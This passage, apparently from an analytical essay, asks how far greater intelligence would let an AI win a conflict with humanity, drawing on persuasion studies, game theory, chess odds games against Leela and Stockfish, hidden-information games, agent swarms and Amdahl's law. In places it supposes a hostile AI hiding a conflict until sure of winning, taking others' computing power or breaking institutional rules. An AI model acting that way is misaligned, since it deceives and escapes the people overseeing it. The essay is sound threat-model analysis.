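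This is good evidence that skill in argument does not automatically give influence over a population. The study had no human persuaders, so it cannot show whether the gap between people and AI shrinks in ordinary life. The chatbot was also told to raise the subject at most once in a relevant conversation, and only where it would not seem suspicious. An AI with its own aims might choose riskier methods, or focus on a few powerful people instead of thousands of voters.

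### Running a business and judging research

So far, only small-scale experiments resemble Barak and Edelman's thought experiment about an AI chief executive. In Vending-Bench, a simulation that the company Andon Labs released in early 2025, language models ran a vending machine for months of simulated time. They started with $500 and had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. The best model ended with about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried it ended with $844. But every model had some runs that collapsed, often because it misread a delivery date and never recovered. Those models are now old, and one person is a weak comparison. Still, the collapses happened because the models failed to notice and correct ordinary mistakes, not because the simulated world was unpredictable. A better machine could notice and correct such mistakes.

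Tests on research tasks show a similar weakness in much newer models. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six of them tasks from its own work and published the results in November 2026 as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* On every task, the models fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

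Such failures support Barak and Edelman's view that AI is ahead of people in some kinds of work and behind in others. But Epoch's employees do the same tasks better, so there must be room for AI to improve, and the failures are not evidence of a ceiling.

### Long tasks and distant predictions

In this debate, "horizon" can mean either the length of a task that an AI can complete, usually measured by how long the task would take a person, or how far into the future the AI can usefully predict. Progress on one is weak evidence of progress on the other.

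The length of tasks that AI can complete has grown rapidly, but this is not evidence that its foresight has grown equally fast. A model can finish a week's programming without predicting anything a week ahead, because it can write a few lines, run a test, correct the mistake and continue. It mainly needs to make few errors and notice the ones it makes. By contrast, a forecast of an election two years away may take only an hour to write, and more work may not improve it.

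Building a company over ten years, like many long-term goals, combines a few large bets on the distant future with many small decisions whose results appear within weeks. If most of the advantage comes from the small decisions, an AI could be a much better chief executive without being much better at predicting the next decade. Barak and Edelman's curve applies to the large bets, so it limits the AI's overall advantage only if success depends mainly on those bets and it is hard to change course afterwards.

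### Measuring the gap against the horizon

Researchers could test this directly by putting the same new questions to three groups: superforecasters, superforecasters with AI helpers, and AI systems alone. The questions would take from a week to ten years to settle, and researchers would plot the gap in accuracy between AI and people against that time. If Barak and Edelman are right, AI's lead over unaided people will rise and then shrink towards zero as the horizon lengthens, while people with AI helpers will keep up at every horizon. Good Judgment has also called for a contest across different horizons, with regular updates and questions from people with real decisions to make.

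The longest questions would take ten years to settle, and even then researchers would not know the best possible score. A computer game can provide both the answers and that score much sooner. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to study forecasts about cause and effect. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision, and play it forward many times to find the true odds of each result. Comparing those odds with the forecasts would show how far people and AI systems each fall short of the best possible score when forecasting 10, 50 or 200 turns ahead.

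The same players could then compete to win, free to revise their plans every turn. If AI systems won easily even though nobody could predict the game 50 turns ahead, a short prediction horizon would not protect against a better strategist. If people with AI helpers won as often as AI systems alone, that would be the first direct support for Barak and Edelman's central claim, though only in a world far simpler than the real one.

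## How far greater skill decides a contest

Strategy games reward skill, but in some simpler contests a more intelligent player gains nothing. In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails and show their pennies at the same time. If the pennies match, Alice wins Bob's penny, and if they differ, Bob wins hers. If Bob tosses his penny each time and shows whichever side comes up, Alice has a half chance of matching it whatever she does, so she breaks even on average. A superintelligence in her place would do no better, because it would have to choose without knowing how Bob's penny had landed.

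### The minimax guarantee

In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that a guarantee of this kind exists in every finite game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. His minimax theorem states that each such game has a value, and that each player has a strategy that secures at least that value on average against any opponent. The strategy often mixes moves at random, though not always in equal proportions. Suppose matching heads pays Alice three pennies, matching tails pays her one, and a mismatch pays Bob two. If Bob shows heads at random three times in eight, Alice's average result is 3 × 3/8 − 2 × 5/8 when she shows heads and 1 × 5/8 − 2 × 3/8 when she shows tails. Both equal −1/8, so she loses an average of an eighth of a penny per round however clever she is.

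The guarantee holds only if neither player sees the other's move in time to respond. It doesn't apply against the robot hand that always wins rock-paper-scissors, because the robot sees its opponent's move and responds in time.

Bob also loses his protection if he picks sides in his head. If he switches sides 60 per cent of the time, Alice can show the opposite of his last choice and gain 20 pennies in 100 rounds. *The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game* (2019) notes that people randomise poorly, and that even someone who has a random mixture in mind finds it very demanding to follow. A program described in *Challenging local realism with human choices* (2018) predicts a player's next choice from at most the last three, though people show fewer biases in competitive games that reward randomness. In *Beating humans in a penny-matching game* (2019), a program that modelled how people reason about their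 opponents beat most of its human players.

Bob can fix this by going back to tossing the coin. Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015) write in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* that not losing is easy, but recognising that an opponent's moves are not random can be arbitrarily hard. Extra intelligence can therefore be very useful against a careless opponent yet useless against one who chooses moves by tossing a coin.

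In larger games the safe strategy exists but may be too hard to find. Perfect play in chess would secure at least a draw for one of the players, but nobody knows what it is, and finding it for chess generalized to boards of any size takes exponential time. Hidden information makes a safe strategy even harder to find. In Stratego, a board game in which players conceal the ranks of their pieces, each player's 40 pieces can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the value of a move in such games depends partly on what the player would have done with other pieces or cards. A bluff, for example, works only if the player would often make the same move with a strong piece. Few people could work out the right frequencies, so the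 minimax theorem gives most people little practical protection.

### Ismail's impossibility theorem

Another theorem seems to rule out superhuman AI altogether. Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, defines a superhuman AI as one that outperforms a representative human in at least one game, is never outperformed in any game, and never plays below the average human standard. He proves that no such AI can exist under three assumptions:

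- **Freedom of the Mind:** the AI cannot copy the human's brain to predict their choices.
- **Access:** the human can read the AI's program and so knows its strategy.
- **Rationality:** the human chooses the best reply to that strategy.

The proof uses the centipede game. In a ten-turn version, two players alternate, and on turn *k* the player to move can stop the game, taking *k* + 1 pounds and leaving *k* − 1 for the other. If nobody stops, the player who moved first gets £12 and the other gets £10. The player on turn 10 therefore does better by stopping, which pays £11 instead of £10. The player on turn 9 can foresee this and does better by stopping first. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, so the first player stops on turn 1, taking £2 and leaving the other nothing. In experiments, most people continue for several turns in long games like this one and earn far more.

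An AI that stops immediately therefore falls below the human average. If an AI usually continues, a human who has read its program can stop just before it would. For example, if the AI plans to stop on turn 7, the human stops on turn 6, takes £7 and leaves the AI £5. The human also does better than the AI when they swap roles, so the AI is not superhuman by Ismail's definition.

The theorem shows the value of knowing an opponent's plans while hiding one's own. It is little guide to intelligence, because it assumes that the human has this advantage. Ismail acknowledges that a superhuman AI becomes possible if any of the three assumptions fails. The rationality assumption is especially demanding, because finding the best reply to a program can be as hard as writing a better program. Anyone can read the source code of Stockfish, a leading chess program, but reading it does not enable an ordinary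 player to beat it. The definition of a superhuman AI is also strict. An AI that beat people at everything else would not qualify if it earned £2 less than a human in one specially chosen game.

### How small advantages add up

Most rivalries involve many decisions, and a small advantage in each can add up. Suppose someone calls coin tosses correctly 51 per cent of the time and bets £1 on each at even money.

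| Bets | Average lead | Typical swing from luck (one standard deviation) | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £0.02 | £1 | 51% |
| 100 | £2 | £10 | 54% |
| 1,000 | £20 | £32 | 73% |
| 10,000 | £200 | £100 | 98% |

The average lead grows in proportion to the number of bets, but the swings from luck grow only with the square root of that number. After 10,000 bets the caller is almost sure to be ahead, though by only about 2 per cent of the money staked. That is a modest income, but it is enough to win a winner-take-all contest.

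A single game of chess is also a long series of decisions, so a player who blunders slightly less often per move will usually win. Gwern makes this argument with Elo ratings, which measure playing strength. A player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where *D* is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91.

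Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating was about 2882, and the chess program Komodo was rated 3358 in 2016. The difference of 476 points gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 per game. If that were its chance of winning each game, Carlsen would win a best-of-five match about once in 500 attempts.

This calculation treats an expected score as a chance of winning, which ignores draws. A score of 0.94 could also mean that Komodo won 88 per cent of games, drew 12 per cent and never lost. Komodo would then fail to win the match only if all five games were drawn, about once in 40,000 matches. Human and computer ratings also come from largely separate pools of players, so the 476-point gap is an estimate.

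### When small advantages do not add up

A better player's small edge can't add up if the contest happens only once. Someone who can bet on only one toss wins 51 per cent of the time, and many important decisions, such as whether to start a war, are closer to that single bet. Placing ten thousand bets on the same toss doesn't help, because they all win or lose together. Similarly, an investor's thousands of trades can all fail together if they rest on one mistaken theory.

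A more skilful agent can also ruin itself by taking risks too large for its advantage, because large losses can end a series early. Suppose our caller stakes a fixed share of their money on each toss. With a stake of 2 per cent, the typical result after 10,000 bets is about seven times the starting sum. With a stake of 10 per cent, the caller still wins 51 per cent of the bets but almost certainly loses practically everything, because a 10 per cent loss followed by a 10 per cent gain leaves them 1 per cent down.

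An opponent can also adapt or leave. Someone who keeps losing to the caller will eventually ask why, or stop betting. Casinos, for example, ban card counters.

In some contests, the weaker side may always have some chance of winning, however large the difference in skill. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, fitted a statistical model to wins and losses in games, sports, and human and animal hierarchies. They found that social hierarchies tend to have many distinct levels, but even clear underdogs often have some chance of winning a challenge. Sports and games had fewer levels and little sign of extra upsets. If an underdog always had a 10 per cent chance, even the most skilled favourite could win no more than 90 per cent of single contests, but would still win 99 per cent of best-of-five series.

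### An amateur against Stockfish

In an odds game, the stronger player starts with fewer pieces, so odds games can measure how much material a given advantage in skill is worth. The blogger titotal played them against Stockfish 14 in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*. With an estimated rating of about 1100 against Stockfish's 3549, titotal would have about one chance in 1.3 million of winning an ordinary game.

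| Missing from Stockfish's side | Material at the start, in points | titotal's approximate win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rook | 39 to 34 | 2% |
| Two bishops | 39 to 33 | 50% |
| Queen | 39 to 30 | 90% |

With an extra queen, titotal won nine games out of ten against Stockfish by avoiding gross blunders and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. Even exchanges increase a relative advantage. Once each side has lost its bishops and knights, a 30 per cent advantage in material has grown to 50 per cent, or 27 points to 18. An extra rook helped much less. It stays in the corner during the opening, and Stockfish usually won back most of the difference before the rook came into play, so titotal needed about 50 games to win one.

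The experiment was a response to Robert Miles, who makes AI safety videos and had compared humanity facing a superhuman AI to an amateur facing a grandmaster. "I can beat Stockfish," titotal answered. "All I need is an extra queen." If people discovered a hostile AI early, it might be far more intelligent than they are but have far fewer resources, and titotal argues that some imbalances in resources are too large for any intelligence to overcome.

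Resources are worth more to people who know how to use them. In a passage that titotal quotes, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points to an international master (the title below grandmaster), but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece by mistake anyway.

### Engines trained to play with fewer pieces

Stockfish was a poor test of how large a disadvantage skill can overcome. It searches for the best move against an excellent opponent, and when it plays without its queen, every move loses against such an opponent. Its search therefore gives little preference to complicated positions, where a human might go wrong, over simple ones.

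Volunteers have since adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on a neural network, to play odds games against humans. Ordinary versions played these games badly. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that when bishops were missing, the network seemed to "hallucinate them back into existence". In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, Kaufman explains that the team retrained existing networks on 100,000 to 500,000 games, typically between a strong network and one that imitates human play. Another developer adds there that the odds networks learned to play a piece down, and that the engine searches on the assumption that its opponent will keep making human mistakes.

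After these changes, titotal's result no longer held at queen odds. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, by December 2025 a human had to be nearly as strong as an international master to break even at queen odds in blitz, where each player has a few minutes. An amateur of titotal's strength would lose almost every game.

The table shows how strong players have fared at smaller odds. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) reports the games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players. The result against grandmaster Joel Benjamin comes from the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, and both rook-odds results come from the Jerusalem report. Classical games allow each player an hour or more.

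| Missing piece | Speed | Opponents | Leela's wins | Draws | Leela's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Blitz | Nakamura | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Knight | Classical | Benjamin | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Rook | Blitz | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39 | 11 | 9 |
| Rook | Classical | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 18 | 8 | 5 |

At the Jerusalem tournament on 29 November 2025, players had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move and could win prize money. Leela played at blitz speed on a home computer, with up to 12 games running at once. Accuracy scores measured how close each player's moves came to an engine's choices. Nobody beat Leela at rook odds with an accuracy below 97 per cent, and some players lost with over 90 per cent. Leela usually won by gradually regaining the material it had given up at the start as its opponents made small errors, much as one would expect from the arithmetic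 of compounding.

Leela did much better in faster games. At rook odds it performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz but only 2321 in classical games. In the thread *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), the chess programmer Chris Whittington objected that blitz results prove little because hurried people make simple mistakes. Kaufman replied that an odds engine's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games, partly conceding the point. Leela's blitz results therefore reflect both chess skill and an advantage in speed. But even in classical games, the Jerusalem report estimates that a player needs a rating of about 2400 to break even with an extra rook, and about 2600 with an extra knight.

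Larger handicaps have produced closer contests. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to win a 30-game blitz match in which Leela played without its queen and the human without a knight. Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games. Several grandmasters failed, even after the organisers allowed more time, before Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, won by 20 points to 14. In a second challenge, which opened on 21 March 2026, Leela played without both knights and each player had three minutes for the whole game. The human needed an overall lead and at least ten wins, and Kaufman expected only someone of about Xiong's strength to succeed.

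Ordinary players also lose more often than their material advantage would suggest, according to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a collection of results from the chess site Lichess. Its author warns that the figures probably overstate Leela's strength, because people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, and many copy Leela's fast play. One reader who had played only about 15 ordinary games beat Leela within about 40 minutes when it started without its bishops and knights.

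That novice's win supports titotal's claim that enough material beats any skill. But the amount needed was much larger than the Stockfish games suggested, and it rose as the engines improved. Nobody knows where it would stop rising. With correct play the human wins at any of the larger handicaps, so an engine can win only if the human errs. The largest handicap an engine can overcome therefore depends on how often people err under pressure, which can't be worked out from the rules of chess. The Lichess analysis includes a guess that there is moderate room for improvement, partly because an engine could study its opponent's past games.

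### Contests with hidden information

Generals and negotiators, unlike chess players, have to act without knowing what the other side has. Programs now beat leading players at several games with hidden information. Sokota and colleagues trained a Stratego program called Ataraxos for a few thousand dollars, and it beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports a match between a program called Obscuro and the top-ranked player of Fog of War chess, in which players cannot see the whole board.

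*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that plays a game closer to war. In Generals.io, both players move at once, every half second, on a mostly hidden map. They capture land that produces more troops, and can feint on one side while attacking on the other. The program learned by playing against itself for seven days on four graphics chips, then beat the two strongest human players.

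The last column of the table treats the program's share of the points as its chance of winning each game.

| Game | Program's result | Share of points | Chance of winning a five-game match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | 15 wins, 4 draws, 1 loss | 85% | 97% |
| Fog of War chess | 16 wins, 4 losses | 80% | 94% |
| Generals.io | 189 wins, 67 losses | 74% | 88% |
| Generals.io | 32 wins, 18 losses | 64% | 75% |

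These shares are lower than Komodo's estimated 94 per cent against Carlsen, probably in part because the games differ. Sokota and colleagues point out that good Stratego players have to randomise a great deal, so a competent player beats a top one more often than in chess. Chess programs have also had decades more development, and the shares in the other games may rise.

In the Stratego match, Niemeijer had 20 games over three weeks to look for weaknesses in Ataraxos, which could not adjust to him. A former world champion called this a large handicap for the program, but it lost only one game. Adapting helps a weaker player only if they can find a weakness and exploit it before the contest ends.

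### From games to real conflicts

None of these games lets a player refuse to play, bring in allies or change the rules. In a real conflict, people could disconnect an AI, decline to trade with it or ask other countries for help. These options could stop a small advantage from adding up, just as a casino can stop a card counter by banning them. But they work only if people know they are in a contest. A reader of titotal's essay objected that a superintelligence would not reveal a conflict until it was sure of winning, so detecting the threat would itself be a contest of intelligence.

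Resources may also be more unequal than in any odds game. titotal imagines the world's armed forces against an AI that still depends on people for electricity, and says it is hard to outthink a missile flying at a server farm at 800 kilometres an hour. But titotal also expects secrets, betrayal, new technology and the greater number of possible strategies to favour the more intelligent side. Another reader points out that strategy games often give their computer opponents huge extra resources, and people still reliably beat them. People are the more intelligent side in those games, but they can also replay the same scenario until they learn the program's habits.

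Practice may be the largest difference. Leela became good at odds games by playing many thousands of them against imitations of human players, while Stockfish, whose preparation was far less suitable, lost to an amateur. A war is much harder to rehearse. An AI might still learn a great deal about human mistakes from texts and conversations, but its skill in an unrehearsed conflict could be closer to Stockfish's at queen odds than to Leela's.

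Richer games could test several of these differences. Generals.io would suit odds games because land produces troops, so an early lead tends to grow. Researchers could start human players with more troops or land than the program, such as twice as much, and find the handicap at which they break even. A head start in resources matters less than we would expect from chess if the program's skill lets it catch up before the human's extra land produces many more troops, and more if the larger side nearly always wins.

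The simulator that Straka and colleagues released also supports team games and free-for-alls, although they have so far trained their program only for two players. Three people who could talk to each other might hold off a program that would beat any of them alone, unless it learned to turn them against each other. Researchers could also let people leave a game or change a rule partway through, and compare programs that had practised for the change with ones that had not. If the unpractised programs lost most of their lead, skill gained by self-play would be a poor guide to how an AI would fare in a conflict nobody had rehearsed.

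## What speed, numbers and computing power add

In most matches between people and game programs, one program faces one person. Outside a game, a developer can run thousands of copies of an AI at once, and each copy may think much faster than a person. A limit on what one AI can do with one problem therefore does not limit what many copies could do. The supply of computing power can also grow, except perhaps for an AI permanently confined to one computer. Gwern points out that humans used their intelligence to gain control of a large share of the energy available to life on Earth, and that they now run supercomputers on some of it. An AI that could earn money could buy more hardware.

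### Which limits each advantage eases

Speed, copying, shared learning and extra hardware are separate advantages. The table shows how much each helps when a reasoner has unsuitable assumptions, needs more computation than it can do, or lacks information.

| Advantage | Unsuitable assumptions | Too much computation | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster thinking | Exposes a bad assumption sooner, if the evidence is there | Large gains on easy problems, small gains on exponential ones | No new facts, but quicker reactions |
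| More copies | Many assumptions tried at once, if the copies differ | Same gains as speed, where the work divides | More places watched and more experiments run |
| Shared learning | One copy's correction reaches all the others | A better method found once helps every copy | All the copies' observations pooled |
| More hardware | Larger models trained on more data | Same gains as speed | No help without sensors or laboratories |

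A mind that thought a thousand times faster than a person would do almost three years' worth of human thinking in a day. During a coin's half-second flight, it would have the equivalent of eight minutes to think. That would be ample time to work out from a camera's measurements how the coin will land, but extra thinking time before the toss would not help it predict the result.

Speed may not make up for a lack of ability. Gwern imagines an ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks. It might arrive at an understanding of human civilisation, but the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant.

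In a chaotic system, the extra information that copies of an AI can collect improves predictions only slightly. Averaging *n* independent measurements cuts the random error by a factor of √*n*. On Heninger's pinball table, predicting one more bounce requires a starting error five times smaller, which takes 25 times as many measurements. Predicting three more bounces takes 15,625 times as many. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* makes the same point about many other kinds of prediction, including forecasts of how societies behave.

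Shared learning has no close human equivalent. A medical school has to train every doctor separately, but a developer who has trained one model can copy it as often as the hardware allows. What the copies can learn still depends on feedback. Sotala cites a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found expertise among weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants but little among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. Forecasters face the same task every day and soon find out whether they were right. If a decision takes ten years to show its results, a million copies can learn from a million such decisions, but only after ten years. Copies also share their faults, so a trick that fools one may fool them all.

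### Cheaper thinking and more of it

The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling very fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research at Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. It fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

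The price of reaching a given score fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. The decline slows over time, from 75-fold a year when a model first reaches the score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance.

One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that the price of reaching a given test score leaves out the cost of retries, checking and human approval, and expected the full cost of a finished job to fall much more slowly. Another pointed out that AI companies make large losses, so investor subsidies may explain part of the fall in price.

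The value of a thirteenfold gain depends on the task. It lets a brute-force search handle fewer than four additional variables, but a firm that uses AI to read contracts can have 13 times as many read for the same money.

The supply of hardware is also growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on the most capable current models, or billions based on cheaper ones. Those agents could easily work more hours than all US knowledge workers.

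Li and Bye based their estimate on shipments of high-bandwidth memory because the supply of these chips limits how many AI processors manufacturers can make. They add that slow construction of data centres could delay when the processors can be used. An AI that wanted more computing power would have to wait for new processors and data centres, or take computing power from someone else.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

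Mathematics shows what scale can do when no physical process limits the work. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium Prize problems is whether speeds in a smooth flow can grow without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they can when a smooth force acts on the fluid. A group of about 10,000 AI agents, working at once, found the proof.

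The proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started. If all 10,000 had worked throughout, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. The effort used about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments a model writes). Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put its cost in the "millions of dollars".

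OpenAI has also published results from much smaller efforts:

| Work | Agents | Computing used |
|---|---|---|
| Ten long-standing problems | Number not given | About $2,000 in total |
| Breakdown of the Euler equations | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours |
| Breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations | About 10,000 | 88 hours and millions of dollars |
| October 2026 release | Mostly one per result | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result, on average |

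The $2,000 in the top row comes from OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and covers only the tokens needed to find the solutions. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help.

The Navier–Stokes proof depended on more than the number of agents. The smaller team had already solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI's researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents over from other problems, gave them the Euler solution, and switched them to a better version of the model during the work. They also passed the most useful ideas from each group to the others, so the agents learned from each other, but people decided what to share. OpenAI did not report a comparison with 100 or 1,000 agents, so the contribution of the last 9,000 is unknown.

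The October release suggests that solving a problem often doesn't require many agents. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and arranged the results in 372 groups, a success rate of about 9 per cent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of three hours of computing per result, excluding failures. If every attempt had taken three hours, each success would have required about 32 hours, including the failed attempts.

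A success rate of 9 per cent is excellent in mathematics, where a computer can check proofs written in a formal language such as Lean and failures are easily discarded. It would not be good enough for a surgeon or a central bank, because they can't discard their failed attempts.

Even in mathematics, checking takes time. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts for errors within a day of releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with code that a computer could check. If each of the remaining 400 or so took a week to check, one mathematician would need about eight years to check them all.

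Understanding the results may take longer still. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research. Mathematicians who advise OpenAI call its maths release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). An AI could use a theorem without waiting for people to understand it, so this delay limits human science more than it limits the AI.

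### Returns to parallel work

Naam, who made the argument from hard problems, now has doubts about large teams of agents as well. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is sceptical that they will bring dramatic increases in capability. Simple arithmetic supports part of that view. If each independent attempt at a problem has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *m* attempts succeeds is

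1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

With a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt, 100 attempts raise the overall chance to 63 per cent, and another 100 raise it only to 87 per cent. If the model lacks an idea that the solution needs, *p* may be so close to zero that a million attempts would fail. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are less independent than the formula assumes.

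Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave a language model a set of real software bugs to fix. It fixed 15.9 per cent of them with one attempt per bug, and 56 per cent with 250 attempts per bug, where only one had to succeed. Automatic tests could identify the repairs that worked. Where no such test existed, the usual ways of choosing an answer, such as taking the most common one, stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

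Coordinating a team of agents gets harder as the team grows. A team of 100 contains 4,950 pairs, and a team of 10,000 contains about 50 million. OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages during the Navier–Stokes work, far fewer than one for every pair. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams. On a financial task that agents could divide into independent parts, a team with a central coordinator scored about 81 per cent higher than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 per cent lower than a single agent.

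Running more copies of an AI is a poor substitute for speed when steps must be done in order, and a single long line of reasoning can sometimes achieve as much as many copies working together. The Anthropic model that found a subexponential method for 3-SAT wrote 14 million tokens, about 1/9,000 as many as the Navier–Stokes agents used. The two problems are too different for a fair comparison of methods, but human experts had failed to solve either one for decades.

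### Amdahl's law

Some steps do not get quicker however fast anyone thinks. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that such steps limit what a faster machine can gain, and his argument applies to any project. If a share *s* of the time is impossible to shorten and the rest goes *k* times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

Suppose a ten-year project includes two years of waiting that nobody can shorten. Then *s*, the share of time that cannot be sped up, is 20 per cent. Even if the other eight years of work took no time, the project would still take two years, so infinitely fast thinking would make it at most five times faster.

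| Share of time that cannot be shortened | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 1,000 times faster | Rest infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 20 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

In the top two rows, nearly all the benefit comes from the first tenfold gain in speed. A superintelligence that thought a million times faster than people would finish those projects only slightly sooner than one that thought a thousand times faster.

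In the Navier–Stokes effort, for example, translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours after the agents had found it. If they had found it instantly, the total time would have fallen from 105 hours to 17, making the whole job about six times faster. However, an AI also did the translation, so a faster AI could have shortened that step too.

Amdahl's formula treats the share *s* as fixed, which is its main weakness as an argument against AI. A laboratory might need ten rounds of work, each with four weeks of thinking and a one-week experiment, for a total of 50 weeks. Instant thinking would cut that to ten weeks, and speed alone could not reduce it further. But an equally fast, better scientist might choose more informative experiments and need only four rounds, which would take four weeks. And if no experiment depended on the result of another, ten laboratories could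 run them all in one week.

The formula also applies to the time one project takes, but a large population of AIs could run many projects at once. With enough laboratories, a thousand teams that each need two years for a project would finish a thousand projects in two years.

### Laboratories, building sites, audiences and institutions

The Covid-19 vaccines show that faster thinking alone can save little time. In January 2020, Moderna finalised its vaccine design two days after scientists in China published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, about eleven months later. Designing it instantly would have saved less than 1 per cent of that time.

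But the eleven months depended partly on how companies and governments organised the work. Earlier vaccines had usually taken years. This one was quicker because companies overlapped stages of testing and made doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked, and governments covered much of the financial risk. The trials still took months because researchers had to wait to see which volunteers caught the disease. A trial of a drug against ageing would take far longer unless researchers found an early sign that the drug was working.

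Construction has similar delays. Engineers usually judge ordinary concrete by its strength after 28 days, and no amount of thought makes a given mix harden sooner. A builder can choose a faster mix, or have a factory cast the parts while workers dig the foundations. Both options cost money and need people or robots on the site, which a fast-thinking AI without a body would have to hire.

Writing faster would not help an AI persuade people, because their reading speed is the limit. An adult who reads about 240 words a minute needs more than a minute to read a typical reply from the AI models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. Running many copies of the AI would help more, because they could talk to millions of people at the same time. But copies cannot make anyone want to discuss politics, and people's reluctance to do so was the main obstacle in the eight-week experiment by Velez and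 colleagues.

Institutions often delay decisions on purpose. Elections come every few years, courts give both sides time to prepare, and regulators invite comments before they change a rule. An AI that needed a government's permission would have to wait like anyone else. It could avoid some of the delay by moving to a country with quicker procedures, or by breaking the rules. These delays restrain an AI only as long as someone enforces them.

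### More code than software

Software development seems to have bottlenecks even though it doesn't depend on slow physical processes. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

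Amdahl's formula gives a rough idea of what could cause such a gap. Suppose AI made the coding part of the work 2.8 times faster but did not speed up the rest, such as testing, review and deciding what to build. Releases would rise by 30 per cent if that other work originally took about 64 per cent of the time. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56 per cent.

The true share may be quite different. Developers may have used AI to improve each release instead of making more of them, and 180 per cent is the top of the range. The 64 per cent also applies to firms that had only begun to use AI, and a firm could shrink that share by letting AI do the testing and review. The download figure suggests a different limit, because users have limited time and attention for new software.

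### Experiments or thinking

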